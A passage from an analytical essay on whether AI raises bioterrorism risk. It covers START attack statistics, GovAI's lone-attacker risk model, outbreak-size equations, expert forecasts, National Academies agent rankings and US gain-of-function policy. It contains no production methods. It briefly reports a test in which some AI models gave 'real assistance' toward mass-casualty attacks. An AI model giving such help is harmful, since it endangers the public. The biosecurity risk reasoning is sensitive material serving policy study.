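Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

START's 28 biological attacks and attempts give an upper bound of 3/28, or about 10.7%. (Solving the equation exactly gives 10.1%.) If more than about one in ten such attacks used an enhanced or novel agent, a run of 28 without one would be surprising. The true share could be far smaller than this bound.

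The same method works with years as the trials. The database covers 34.5 years without an epidemic started by terrorists, so the upper bound is about 0.087 a year, or one every 11 or 12 years. This record can't rule out a rate close to that, which would be alarming for an event that could kill millions.

For estimating the risk of an epidemic, even 28 is too many trials, because only attacks with transmissible agents should count. Ricin can't start an epidemic, so even a hundred ricin attacks would be no evidence of how often a transmissible agent would start one. Binder doesn't break down the 28 by agent, but suppose that three of them used transmissible agents. The shortcut, which fails for small numbers, would then give 100%, while the exact equation would give 63%. The absence of epidemics is therefore good evidence that terrorists rarely attack with transmissible agents, but almost no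 evidence of how likely such an attack would be to start an epidemic.

The attempts aren't fully independent either. Aum Shinrikyo made several of them, with the same people and probably the same mistakes, so those attempts provide less information than the same number by separate groups.

The most serious weakness is that the rule assumes *p* stays the same. If a new technology makes attacks easier, the older trials measure a probability that no longer applies. START's data end in June 2024, before OpenAI released o3, the model that outscored most expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. The database therefore contains no trials with models at least that capable, so the rule can't give any bound below 100% for attacks using them. The older attacks are still informative if the obstacles that defeated them remain, but AI may be removing those obstacles.

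### Past failures and the barriers that AI may lower

The national security analyst Peter Bergen takes a sceptical view of this history in his September 2026 essay for CTC Sentinel, the Combating Terrorism Center's journal. He argues that after 2001 American officials became so preoccupied with terrorists armed with weapons of mass destruction that they went to war in Iraq, while the weapons terrorists actually made were crude and killed few people. Al-Qaeda in Iraq used chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but according to the CIA officer who led operations against the network, the blasts killed people and the chlorine did not. The Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and ruled a population larger than New York City's, but produced only weak mustard gas. Bergen also describes three militants, in Britain, Germany and India, who tried to make ricin weapons but never used one.

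He adds that terrorists have easier ways to kill. The gunman who attacked the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016 had no training from a terrorist group and killed 49 people, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters did.

Bergen argues that terrorists failed because such weapons were very hard to make, but that AI and synthetic biology may now make this easier. He notes that militants are often well educated, frequently in engineering, and have started using AI for more than propaganda. According to interviews with 27 former members, the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though not for weapons of mass destruction.

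Bleek's account of Aum Shinrikyo partly supports this reply. He thinks the cult failed as much through bungling as through the inherent difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be less inept. Good advice can prevent bungling, and a chatbot might supply it. But Bleek also says that the cult faced several obstacles, and that if it had overcome the one that probably stopped it, others would probably have stopped it instead.

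The effect of AI then depends on how many of the obstacles it lowers, and moderate help with all of them can matter much more than complete help with one. Suppose a group must overcome four independent obstacles and has a 20% chance with each. Its overall chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. If AI removes one obstacle completely, the overall chance rises to 0.8%. If AI instead raises the chance of overcoming each obstacle to 50%, the overall chance rises to about 6%.

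Advice may not be enough to overcome some obstacles. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, as saying that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria". He contrasted this with chemical weapons, for which a trained person can follow a recipe. His view fits the laboratory trial in which a mid-2025 model gave novices no significant help.

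It is also unclear whether terrorists have lacked the ability or the interest. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning points out that the Oregon attack showed crude bioterrorism to be feasible, but few groups took it up. If terrorists prefer guns and vehicles, better advice may change little. But lack of ability can also destroy interest. Of 32 plots in START's database that the plotters abandoned, most of them presumably chemical, at least 12 led to a conventional plot. Aum Shinrikyo's leader was so discouraged by his biological failures that he decided American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. With better technical help, some of these people might have persisted.

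The sceptical argument and the reply cover different agent classes. Bergen's evidence of past failure concerns chemicals, toxins and anthrax, so it is strong evidence about known, non-transmissible agents but very little evidence about transmissible ones. His point that terrorists prefer simple weapons applies to every class, especially novel agents, which are the hardest to make.

The claim that AI lowers barriers also has its strongest historical support in known, non-transmissible agents, because people have tried and failed to use them and left some record of what went wrong. Transmissible agents have no comparable series of failures, so the case for them has to rest on tests of AI models and judgements about laboratory skill. For novel agents, Bergen cites an announcement in August 2026 that Stanford scientists had used AI to design and make 16 new viruses. Those viruses do not cause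 disease, and he says such work is still highly complex and requires special laboratories. He also cites a test by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism in which a third of 27 AI models gave "real assistance" towards a mass-casualty attack, but that result covers weapons of mass destruction in general, so it can't be assigned to any one class of biological agent.

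## Transmissible agents and GovAI's model of a lone attacker

No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic, so an estimate of that risk has to rest on judgements about people, laboratories and disease instead of a count of past cases. Righetti, a senior research fellow at the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), attempted such an estimate in his 2025 report on AI and bioterrorism. AI companies regularly test how well their models do at biological work, and Righetti wanted to know what a result implies about the chance of an epidemic and how many people might die in one.

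### One attacker and one class of agent

The attacker in Righetti's model is an individual or a group of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters, fits this description, but Aum Shinrikyo doesn't because more than five of its members worked on weapons. The agent is a virus, and the outcome is an epidemic. Righetti defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a transmissible pathogen that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years, which includes COVID-19 but excludes the anthrax letters.

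He chose epidemics because few other attacks could kill as many people. He chose lone attackers because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. Several studies he cites suggest that trained specialists and better-funded groups may already have much of the ability they would need, in which case AI would help them less.

Righetti judges that lone attacks of this kind are now very unlikely because of three technical barriers. An attacker would have to identify an agent that could start an epidemic, do the laboratory work, and plan and carry out the attack without being stopped. Many of the experts he interviewed thought that no single barrier blocks every attempt. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack gets through only if the holes line up.

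For each barrier, Righetti proposes a test result that would show AI weakening it. The laboratory threshold is a randomised trial in which access to AI raises the share of science graduates who complete the work by ten percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. The planning threshold is an average score of 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory", from a panel of national security judges for plans that graduates wrote with AI. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5. The threshold for finding an agent is met if an expert team working in a secure setting proposes one that most of a similar panel thinks is likely to be comparable to COVID-19.

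Outsiders can check the laboratory threshold because it specifies the people, the kind of work and the size of the improvement. A shorter trial with novices found no significant improvement from mid-2025 models. The threshold for finding an agent is much harder to check. The work would be secret, and the result would be an opinion, since nobody could ethically test whether the proposed agent would start an epidemic.

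### From capable people to expected deaths

The model combines six estimates:

- how many people have a given level of training
- what share of them could produce a virus in a laboratory
- what share would get past the police and other defences
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to become an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti made these estimates for the present and for two possible futures, in both of which he assumed that nobody had added new safeguards.

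| | Today | AI helps with laboratory work and planning | AI also helps find an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People able to produce a virus and evade defences | 89,000 | 981,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| Deaths if one happens | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 10 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 52,000 |

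When AI helps with laboratory work and planning, the number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the yearly risk grows only sevenfold. Most of the extra people have no doctorate in laboratory biology, and Righetti estimates that they are less likely to try than people with one. In every group, he expects fewer than one person in a million to try in a given year.

In the model's third scenario, AI also helps the attacker find a new agent. Compared with the second scenario, this raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by only about a quarter but quadruples the deaths from each epidemic. The change of agent class therefore matters mainly because it makes each epidemic deadlier. Righetti calls such an agent "novel", but he also applies the word to new strains of existing viruses, so his class overlaps with enhanced agents.

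Righetti takes the death tolls from natural pandemics, which he considers a suitable proxy because there is plenty of data on them. Most of the sources and surveys he compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. If he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the range falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so more than half of the average comes from the small chance of an epidemic that large.

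That long tail probably also explains why multiplying the table's rows doesn't give its figure for expected deaths. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths is 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti gives 2,000. He ran the model 100,000 times with varied inputs and appears to have reported the median, which is lower than the average when a few runs have huge death tolls. "Expected deaths" normally means the average, so the expected toll under his assumptions is probably higher than his headline figures.

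The 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic has the least evidence. Righetti couldn't derive it from the historical record, so he relied on an earlier risk study and private conversations with experts. When a survey asked experts and forecasters whether anyone has already described an agent that could start an epidemic today, the answers fell into two clusters. Righetti gave the survey little weight, partly because some participants seem to have misunderstood the question. If the disagreement is real, though, a figure in the middle matches neither group's view.

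Righetti's 90% range for today's yearly risk is 0.02% to 1.4%, a 70-fold difference. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers. Their median estimates were 0.1% a year today and 0.6% a year if AI helped with laboratory work and planning. These estimates are reassuring about Righetti's judgement, but they don't independently confirm the result because the reviewers put their numbers into the same model.

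The model omits states, organised groups, accidents, toxins, anthrax and chemical weapons, and its headline figures count only deaths. Righetti therefore suggests treating the results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at a given level of ability. He still ranks today's risk from lone attackers well below other public health priorities, and recommends targeted safeguards rather than broad restrictions.

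### How spread changes the size of an outbreak

Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. R is 0 for a non-transmissible agent, between 0 and 1 for a weakly transmissible agent, and above 1 for a transmissible agent.

Suppose an attack directly infects 100 people. They infect another 100 × R people, who infect another 100 × R², and so on. If R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last, and the expected total is

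100 × (1 + R + R² + R³ + …) = 100/(1 − R).

This gives 100 cases when R is 0, 200 when R is 0.5, and 1,000 when R is 0.9.

If R is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and the outbreak keeps growing until it begins to run out of people to infect. The total then depends on the size of the population. The standard tool for this case is the final size equation,

z = 1 − exp(−Rz),

where z is the share of the population that eventually becomes infected.

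The equation comes from calculating the share of people who escape infection. In a population of N people, zN become infected, and each of them exposes an average of R others. That makes RzN exposures in total, or Rz per person. If exposures fall at random, the chance that a particular person has none is exp(−Rz). People with no exposures escape infection, and they make up 1 − z of the population, so 1 − z = exp(−Rz).

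The equation has no simple algebraic solution, but it can be solved by repeated guessing. With R at 1.5, a first guess of 0.5 for z gives 1 − exp(−0.75), or about 0.53. Putting 0.53 back in gives about 0.55, and further rounds settle at 0.58. With no response and no existing immunity, about 58% of the population would become infected.

The table applies both formulas to a city of one million people, none of them immune, where an attack directly infects 100.

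| R | Class | Expected total infected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Non-transmissible | 100 |
| 0.5 | Weakly transmissible | 200 |
| 0.9 | Weakly transmissible | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | Transmissible | About 176,000 |
| 1.5 | Transmissible | About 583,000 |
| 2 | Transmissible | About 797,000 |

Raising R from 0.9 to 1.1 makes the outbreak about 176 times as large, even though each patient infects about one other person in both cases.

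A reproduction number above 1 also changes what limits the outbreak. Below 1, an attack that directly infects twice as many people causes twice as many cases in total, so the harm depends on what the attacker can manage. Above 1, doubling the number of people first infected hardly changes the total, because the population sets the limit. An attacker with few resources can usually cause only a small attack with a non-transmissible agent. Transmissible agents matter so much in claims about lone attackers because they remove that limit.

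No other class label can change the death toll as much as "transmissible" can. Lethality, which is most of what "Category A" conveys, can't exceed 100% of those infected. If a non-transmissible agent infects 100 people and kills half of them, 50 die. If an agent with an R of 1.5 kills only one in 200 of those it infects, about 2,900 people die in the city of one million. An "enhanced" or "novel" agent is worse only to the extent that it spreads better, kills a larger share of those it infects, or meets less immunity.

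The final size equation leaves out many factors, most of which would make the outbreak smaller. People avoid each other during an outbreak, and health authorities isolate patients, trace their contacts and vaccinate, all of which lower R. Existing immunity also lowers it. If half the city were already immune, an R of 1.5 would fall to 0.75, and 100 initial cases would lead to about 400 in total instead of 583,000. The equation also treats everyone as equally likely to meet everyone else, whereas real contacts cluster in homes, schools and workplaces. An outbreak can also die out by chance while it is still small, even if R is above 1. Finally, the equation doesn't show how fast the outbreak spreads, and a slow outbreak leaves far more time to respond than a fast one.

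Whether an agent counts as "weakly transmissible" or "transmissible" depends partly on the population, because immunity and behaviour affect R. The same virus can have an R above 1 in one country and below 1 in another, and its R can rise above or fall below 1 within a single country as people change their behaviour. A speaker who calls an agent transmissible is therefore making an assumption about who would be exposed to it and how they would respond.

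### What experts forecast

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of a larger group about epidemics, which did not restrict the attacker to an individual or a small group. The survey asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to forecast the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that causes more than 100,000 deaths. The participants then gave new forecasts assuming that AI had reached particular levels of ability.

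The median expert put the risk at 0.3% with no assumption about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that the figure rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to produce a common virus. In the second case, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

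Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. Williams and colleagues then tested this and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched them. If the experts meant their conditional forecasts literally, they should have put the risk for 2028 at about 1.5% once they learned this.

A later survey shows little sign of such a jump. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the institute surveyed a different panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3's release. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question was broader. An outbreak counted if it caused either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and "human-caused" explicitly covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

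The two panels may have held different views. People may also overstate how much a development would change their minds when asked in a survey to imagine it. A scenario in which AI outperforms virologists offers a plausible cause, like those that inflated estimates in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. If that happened here, the 1.5% is a less reliable guide to present risk than the 0.3%, although neither panel had seen the much stronger models of late 2026.

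The later panel also forecast the result of the trial with novices before learning it. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with AI to complete the core tasks, so most of the panel expected substantial uplift that did not appear. Virologists overestimated both groups' results the most and superforecasters overestimated them the least, though the samples were too small to be sure of the order. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

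Forecasts varied widely around these medians. In the first round of that survey, a quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The answers moved closer together after participants saw the trial results and each other's forecasts. Parry and colleagues also asked what the panel would forecast if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Like Righetti, the panel expected a large gain in laboratory ability to produce a smaller increase in risk, because an attacker still has to want to start an epidemic and overcome the other barriers.

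The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast various disasters, including human-caused epidemics. An event counts if it reaches a threshold for either deaths or equivalent damage, for example 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. An epidemic that killed few people but disrupted trade could count, so these forecasts aren't a direct update of the experts' 0.3%.

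### "Epidemic" already names a class

These survey questions did not need the word "transmissible", because an agent has to spread between people to cause an epidemic in the sense the forecasters meant. That requirement already excludes anthrax, ricin and botulinum toxin. The threshold of 100,000 deaths also excludes outbreaks of transmissible agents that health authorities contain early.

This narrowing has a large effect on the probability. The START database records 28 biological attacks or attempts by non-state actors in 34.5 years, or about 0.81 a year. If such events happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is

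1 − exp(−0.81) ≈ 56%.

That is more than 180 times the experts' 0.3%. Quoting 0.3% as "the risk of bioterrorism" makes biological attacks sound far rarer than they are.

Expected harm supports the opposite conclusion. Tin and colleagues attributed 19 deaths to biological agents over 31 years, or about 0.6 a year. A 0.3% annual chance of more than 100,000 deaths means at least 300 expected deaths a year, roughly 500 times as many. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a count and the second is a guess that includes events other than terrorism, but the guess would have to be several hundred times too high for the two to be equal.

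Righetti's 0.15% and the survey's 0.3% are estimates for similar events, but neither event contains the other. Righetti counts epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths, but only if a lone attacker or very small group causes them. The survey requires ten times as many deaths but also includes attacks by states and larger groups. The conjunction rule therefore doesn't determine which figure should be higher. Their closeness is weak evidence that either is right, and Righetti worked on both studies.

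### Agents that pandemic tests miss

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, a February essay in Time, Hersman and Nelson (2026) welcome AI companies' work on pandemics but say that the field has become "overly focused" on a lone terrorist with a virus. They argue that it therefore neglects states and organised groups, along with non-transmissible biological agents, chemical weapons and improvised explosives.

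They also argue that tests for pandemic viruses are poor proxies for the other threats, because the technical steps differ. A model that does badly on virology questions might still give useful help with a toxin, and a safeguard that blocks questions about viruses might allow questions about toxins. They want separate tests for each kind of weapon, and they criticize some companies for publishing results on pandemics without saying whether the same models could help with chemical or explosive attacks.

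This objection is hard to answer on its own terms, and it fits Righetti's view that other kinds of misuse need separate analysis. He limited his scope to allow more depth, which becomes a problem when readers treat the result as a verdict on "AI and bioweapons" or when nobody does the other studies. Hersman and Nelson don't measure how the field divides its effort, so their claim about neglect rests on their own knowledge of the field.

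The case for putting the largest harms first is still strong. Righetti calculates that if AI added half a percentage point to the annual chance of an epidemic that killed 300,000 people, expected deaths would rise by 1,500 a year. To cause even 1,000 deaths a year with non-transmissible agents, terrorists would have to carry out ten attacks, each killing 100 people, twenty times as many as the anthrax letters killed. Righetti also expects that society would strengthen its defences after the first few such attacks.

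He adds that a terrorist who wants to kill 100 people can already use conventional weapons such as explosives, so AI help with a toxin might change the weapon without much changing the number of deaths. An attacker who wants to kill hundreds of thousands has no comparable conventional substitute, so AI help with a transmissible agent could lead to additional deaths.

Righetti acknowledges an exception to this argument. In 1993 the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a large anthrax attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, as many as some pandemics. He excludes this case because it would probably take industrial production and at least a moderately well-funded organisation. That is fair in a model of lone attackers, but non-transmissible agents then look minor partly because the model leaves out the people most able to use them on a large scale. Hersman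 and Nelson's complaints about the attacker and the agent are therefore connected. If the model included states and organised groups, the gap in severity between transmissible and non-transmissible agents would be much smaller.

Hersman and Nelson also offer a reason to watch for smaller threats that does not depend on how many people those threats would kill. They say that someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack with AI today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow". If so, a system that responds only to signs of a pandemic would miss earlier warnings about the same person. They give no example, and some plotters in START's database abandoned their plots for conventional ones. Still, monitoring for early signs could be worthwhile even if only a few attackers moved on to more dangerous weapons.

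A company can accept the case for prioritizing the largest harms and still test for the others. Expected deaths are a good guide to where most of the money and the strongest safeguards should go, but they don't show what a model can do with an untested class of agent. Hersman and Nelson think companies can't close this gap alone, because governments hold the classified intelligence about attackers. They propose partnerships in which staff with security clearance could examine that intelligence alongside companies' data on how people use their models.

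## Known, enhanced and novel agents in the National Academies' reports

An agent's ability to spread affects its death toll more than its origin does, but public warnings often stress origin, as in McCallum's warning about "new pathogens". The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government, have published two reports that compare agents of different origins. The 2018 report ranks known, enhanced and novel agents by level of concern, and the 2025 report assesses which kinds of agents people could design with the help of AI tools.

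### The 2018 ranking

The US Department of Defense requested the first report, the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), to learn which misuses of synthetic biology deserved the most attention. Synthetic biology is the set of tools that biologists use to modify organisms or create new ones. The 2018 committee covered engineered agents, which the CDC's experts had left out in 1999. It rated twelve abilities that an attacker might gain, instead of rating particular agents. Five of these abilities concern pathogens, and the others concern toxins and other chemicals, or changes to the human body.

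The committee used a five-point scale, from low to high concern, for each of four factors:

- usability of the technology, meaning how easy the work is
- usability as a weapon, including how many people it could harm and how predictable the result would be
- requirements of actors, meaning the expertise, money and organization an attacker would need
- potential for mitigation, meaning how well others could prevent, recognize and respond to an attack

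A higher rating always means more concern, so "high" for requirements of actors means that an attacker would need little, and "high" for mitigation means that defenders could do little.

| Ability | Agent class | Technology | Weapon | Actors | Mitigation | Overall concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-creating known viruses | Known | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium-low | Highest |
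| Making existing bacteria more dangerous | Enhanced | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Highest |
| Making existing viruses more dangerous | Enhanced | Medium-low | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Moderate to high |
| Creating new pathogens | Novel | Low | Medium-high | Low | Medium-high | Lower |
| Re-creating known bacteria | Known | Low | Medium | Low | Medium-low | Lower |

If "low" counts as 1 and "high" as 5, the rows add up to 14, 14, 12, 10 and 7, which fits the overall ranking. But the committee ranked the abilities by discussion, and adding up the rows for the other seven puts some of them in the wrong order.

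The committee ranked re-creating a known virus among its greatest concerns, but ranked re-creating a known bacterium low because it was much harder. Someone who says only "a known agent" leaves out whether it is a virus or a bacterium, which affected the ranking at least as much as whether the agent was known or novel. The low rank doesn't mean that known bacteria are a minor threat, because the committee considered only what synthetic biology adds. The anthrax letters, for example, used a known bacterium and did not depend on synthetic biology.

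New pathogens ranked low because they would be hard to make. The committee worried that people might have no immunity to one, that doctors might at first suspect a more familiar disease, and that nobody would be sure which treatment to use. But nobody had yet shown the ability to design, build and test a completely new pathogen. The committee expected such a project to need a well-funded team with deep expertise in several technologies, and thought that attackers might avoid it because they could not be confident of the result. Compared with known viruses, new pathogens raised the same level of concern for use as weapons and two steps more for mitigation, but four steps less for technology and two steps less for requirements of actors.

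The National Academies gave the rule that a new pathogen is harder to make the more it differs from natural ones. This implies that the difficulty rises gradually, with no sharp line between enhanced and novel agents. The committee warned that its concern about new pathogens would increase substantially if the technical barriers fell.

The ranking doesn't give probabilities, and reading "highest concern" as "most likely" is the same mistake people make with Category A. The committee saw no classified intelligence, did not study what particular attackers wanted, and did not say how much more concerning one group of abilities was than the next.

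### What the 2025 report expected of AI

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) addressed the narrower question of how much AI adds to these risks. Its committee examined specialized tools trained on biological data, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. General chatbots were outside its scope. The committee estimated the uplift from AI (ΔAI) for three design tasks.

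| Task | Closest agent class | Could the AI tools of early 2025 do it? | Largest likely threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designing simple molecules such as toxins | Non-transmissible, known or altered | Yes | Local |
| Making an existing pathogen more virulent | Enhanced | Only in limited respects | Epidemic or pandemic |
| Designing a virus from scratch | Novel | No | Epidemic or pandemic |

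AI was most capable with the types of agent that could do the least harm. The committee considered designing a virus from scratch the most significant uplift AI could provide, but found no tool that could do it and no dataset suitable for training one.

The report's main reason was the shortage of data. AlphaFold was trained on about 200,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. To design a virus, a model would need similarly good data connecting a virus's genetic sequence to its behaviour, and sequences alone are not enough. Scientists have deposited more than 15 million sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19 in one repository, but have measured the behaviour of only a small fraction of those variants.

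Complexity was another reason. How a virus spreads and how ill it makes people depend on many interacting parts of the virus and on the body it infects. Human viruses have evolved these traits over very long periods, and most changes make a virus less fit. The National Academies also raised the possibility that the evolution of viruses is chaotic, like the weather, so that no computer could predict it far ahead. This is the least persuasive part of the argument, because a designer may not need to predict a virus's long-term evolution to make one that works at first.

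The committee's last reason applies to every class of agent. Even with better design tools, someone still has to make and test what a model designs, though there may be fewer designs to test.

These findings don't cover re-creating a known virus, which ranked joint first in 2018. It was not among the three tasks because it requires no new design. The report therefore provides little evidence about the most common public claim, that a chatbot could help a novice with a known agent. It provides much better evidence about claims that AI will let someone invent a pathogen.

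Because the technology was changing quickly, the committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government would watch for particular kinds of data and capabilities and reassess the risk when they appeared. One development that would prompt a reassessment was an AI model that could predictably generate a novel virus able to reproduce.

### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

That condition came closer to being met about six months after the report came out. In September 2025, researchers announced that they had used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that 16 of the designs produced viable phages. These are probably the 16 viruses that Bergen's CTC Sentinel essay dates to August 2026.

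The statement that no AI tool can design a virus from scratch now looks out of date, at least if "from scratch" can include starting from a known phage, as these researchers did. The committee's judgement about viruses that could cause an epidemic in people still stands, because phages don't infect people and reproducing in bacteria is a much easier test for a virus than spreading through a human population. It is also debatable whether 16 successes show that the tools can do this "predictably".

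Writers disagree about which class the phages belong to. The researchers call them "novel" in the title of their paper, which is listed in the references of *PhageBench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand phage genomes. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a set of notes on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes a "significantly modified virus", which sounds more like an altered known virus. Chan and colleagues say the phages are substantially novel, but also cite later work in which AI-designed phages stayed close to known ones. Either way, the phages are harmless to people, so they are neither enhanced nor novel biological agents. A headline about "new viruses made with AI" would be accurate but could badly mislead readers about weapons.

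Chan and colleagues offer a good way to separate these claims. They distinguish seven achievements, from predicting how a molecule works, through designing a protein, a gene and a whole genome, to making a viable organism and finally a hazardous one. The phages reached the sixth. As of the September 2026 review, no published study had shown AI designing a novel human pathogen that then worked in laboratory tests. This is weaker evidence of AI's limits than it may seem, because responsible scientists have strong reasons not to attempt such a study, and anyone who succeeded might not publish it.

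AI progress has also weakened the 2025 report's distinction between chatbots and biological tools. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, has designed new proteins that worked when scientists tested them. They also describe a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity-related computer tasks. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant uplift. Measured uplift has so far been much larger on computer tasks than in the laboratory, though some of that gap may come from the newer study's different tasks and models. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis which argues that the need for hands-on skill is overstated.

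Other assessments from 2026 vary in how clearly they separate the classes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI increases biological risk overall. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites an April warning from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from different countries, that AI's progress in tasks such as pathogen design was lowering the expertise needed for misuse. The evidence supports the claims that AI helps novices with some computer tasks and that specialists can use it to design simple viruses. These claims are more modest than the idea that novices will soon design new pathogens, which a listener could easily take from the warning.

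The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) separates these ideas better by distinguishing between lowering the barriers to existing abilities and raising the "ceiling of harm", which means giving even experts new or substantially enhanced abilities. Claims about known agents mostly concern lowering barriers, while those about novel agents mostly concern raising the ceiling. Enhanced agents fit both, because the forum expects that AI systems able to operate biological tools on a user's behalf could let non-experts attempt modifications previously beyond them.

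None of these sources updates the 2018 committee's ranking of the three classes. The need for physical work remains the strongest reason to expect that novel agents are still the hardest to make. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes in a 2026 brief that someone would have to make and evaluate an AI-generated design before anyone knew whether it had practical use or posed the predicted risk. The Belfer Center agrees that the need for laboratories, equipment and trained people is still an obstacle, but judges that this obstacle is weakening.

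### "Enhanced" in US research policy

The word "enhanced" has a more official history than "novel", because the US government has had to decide which research to fund. In 2024 the White House science office, OSTP, issued a policy on risky biological research that replaced three earlier policies and defined two kinds of pathogen. *Category 2* (2025), the University of Central Florida's guide for its researchers, quotes both definitions.

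A pathogen with pandemic potential is one "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread in a human population" that would also probably cause moderate to severe disease or death. A pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP) is a pathogen of this kind that results from experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily, make it more virulent or undermine people's existing immunity to it. A PEPP must also be one that may pose a significant threat to public health, how health systems function or national security.

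The 2024 policy's definition of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP) applies whatever the starting agent was, but it excludes natural pathogens that nobody has altered. Natural smallpox could have pandemic potential but could not be a PEPP. The definition also excludes any agent that remains non-transmissible, however else it is enhanced. If Aum Shinrikyo had made its anthrax more lethal, the anthrax would have been an enhanced agent in the ordinary sense but not a PEPP. A claim that AI could help make "an enhanced pathogen" is therefore much narrower, and describes a much worse event, if the speaker means a PEPP.

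The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) describes pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs) as "novel viral strains" that scientists have engineered to be more transmissible or lethal. The phrase makes sense, since an altered strain is new. But if every enhanced agent is also novel, the word "novel" no longer identifies the agents that are furthest from nature and hardest to make.

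The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, the White House issued an executive order that told OSTP to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain of function means giving an organism a new or stronger ability. Reason (2025) reported that the order's definition was broader than earlier ones, and that by mid-September the deadlines had passed without a new policy. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how laboratory safety specialists understood the 2024 policy, say it was introduced and "then quickly rescinded".

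The replacement was nearly eleven months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, and NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives its release date as 28 July. The new policy formally replaces the 2024 policy. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research but not an enhanced pathogen. Under that definition, the research "enhances a property or properties of a biological agent" in ways that make the agent more dangerous, and it must also be capable of causing significant negative consequences for society.

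The 2026 policy's definition covers far more than PEPPs. A biological agent can be a microbe or a toxin, and the harm can be to people, animals, plants, food or equipment. Pandemic potential is no longer required, so work to make anthrax more dangerous could now qualify. The policy also covers work that most people wouldn't call enhancement, including bringing back an eradicated agent, which is a known agent in the ordinary sense, and creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules and would be novel in almost any sense. "Dangerous gain-of-function" can therefore involve known, enhanced or novel agents, and a listener can't tell from the phrase alone which kind the speaker means.

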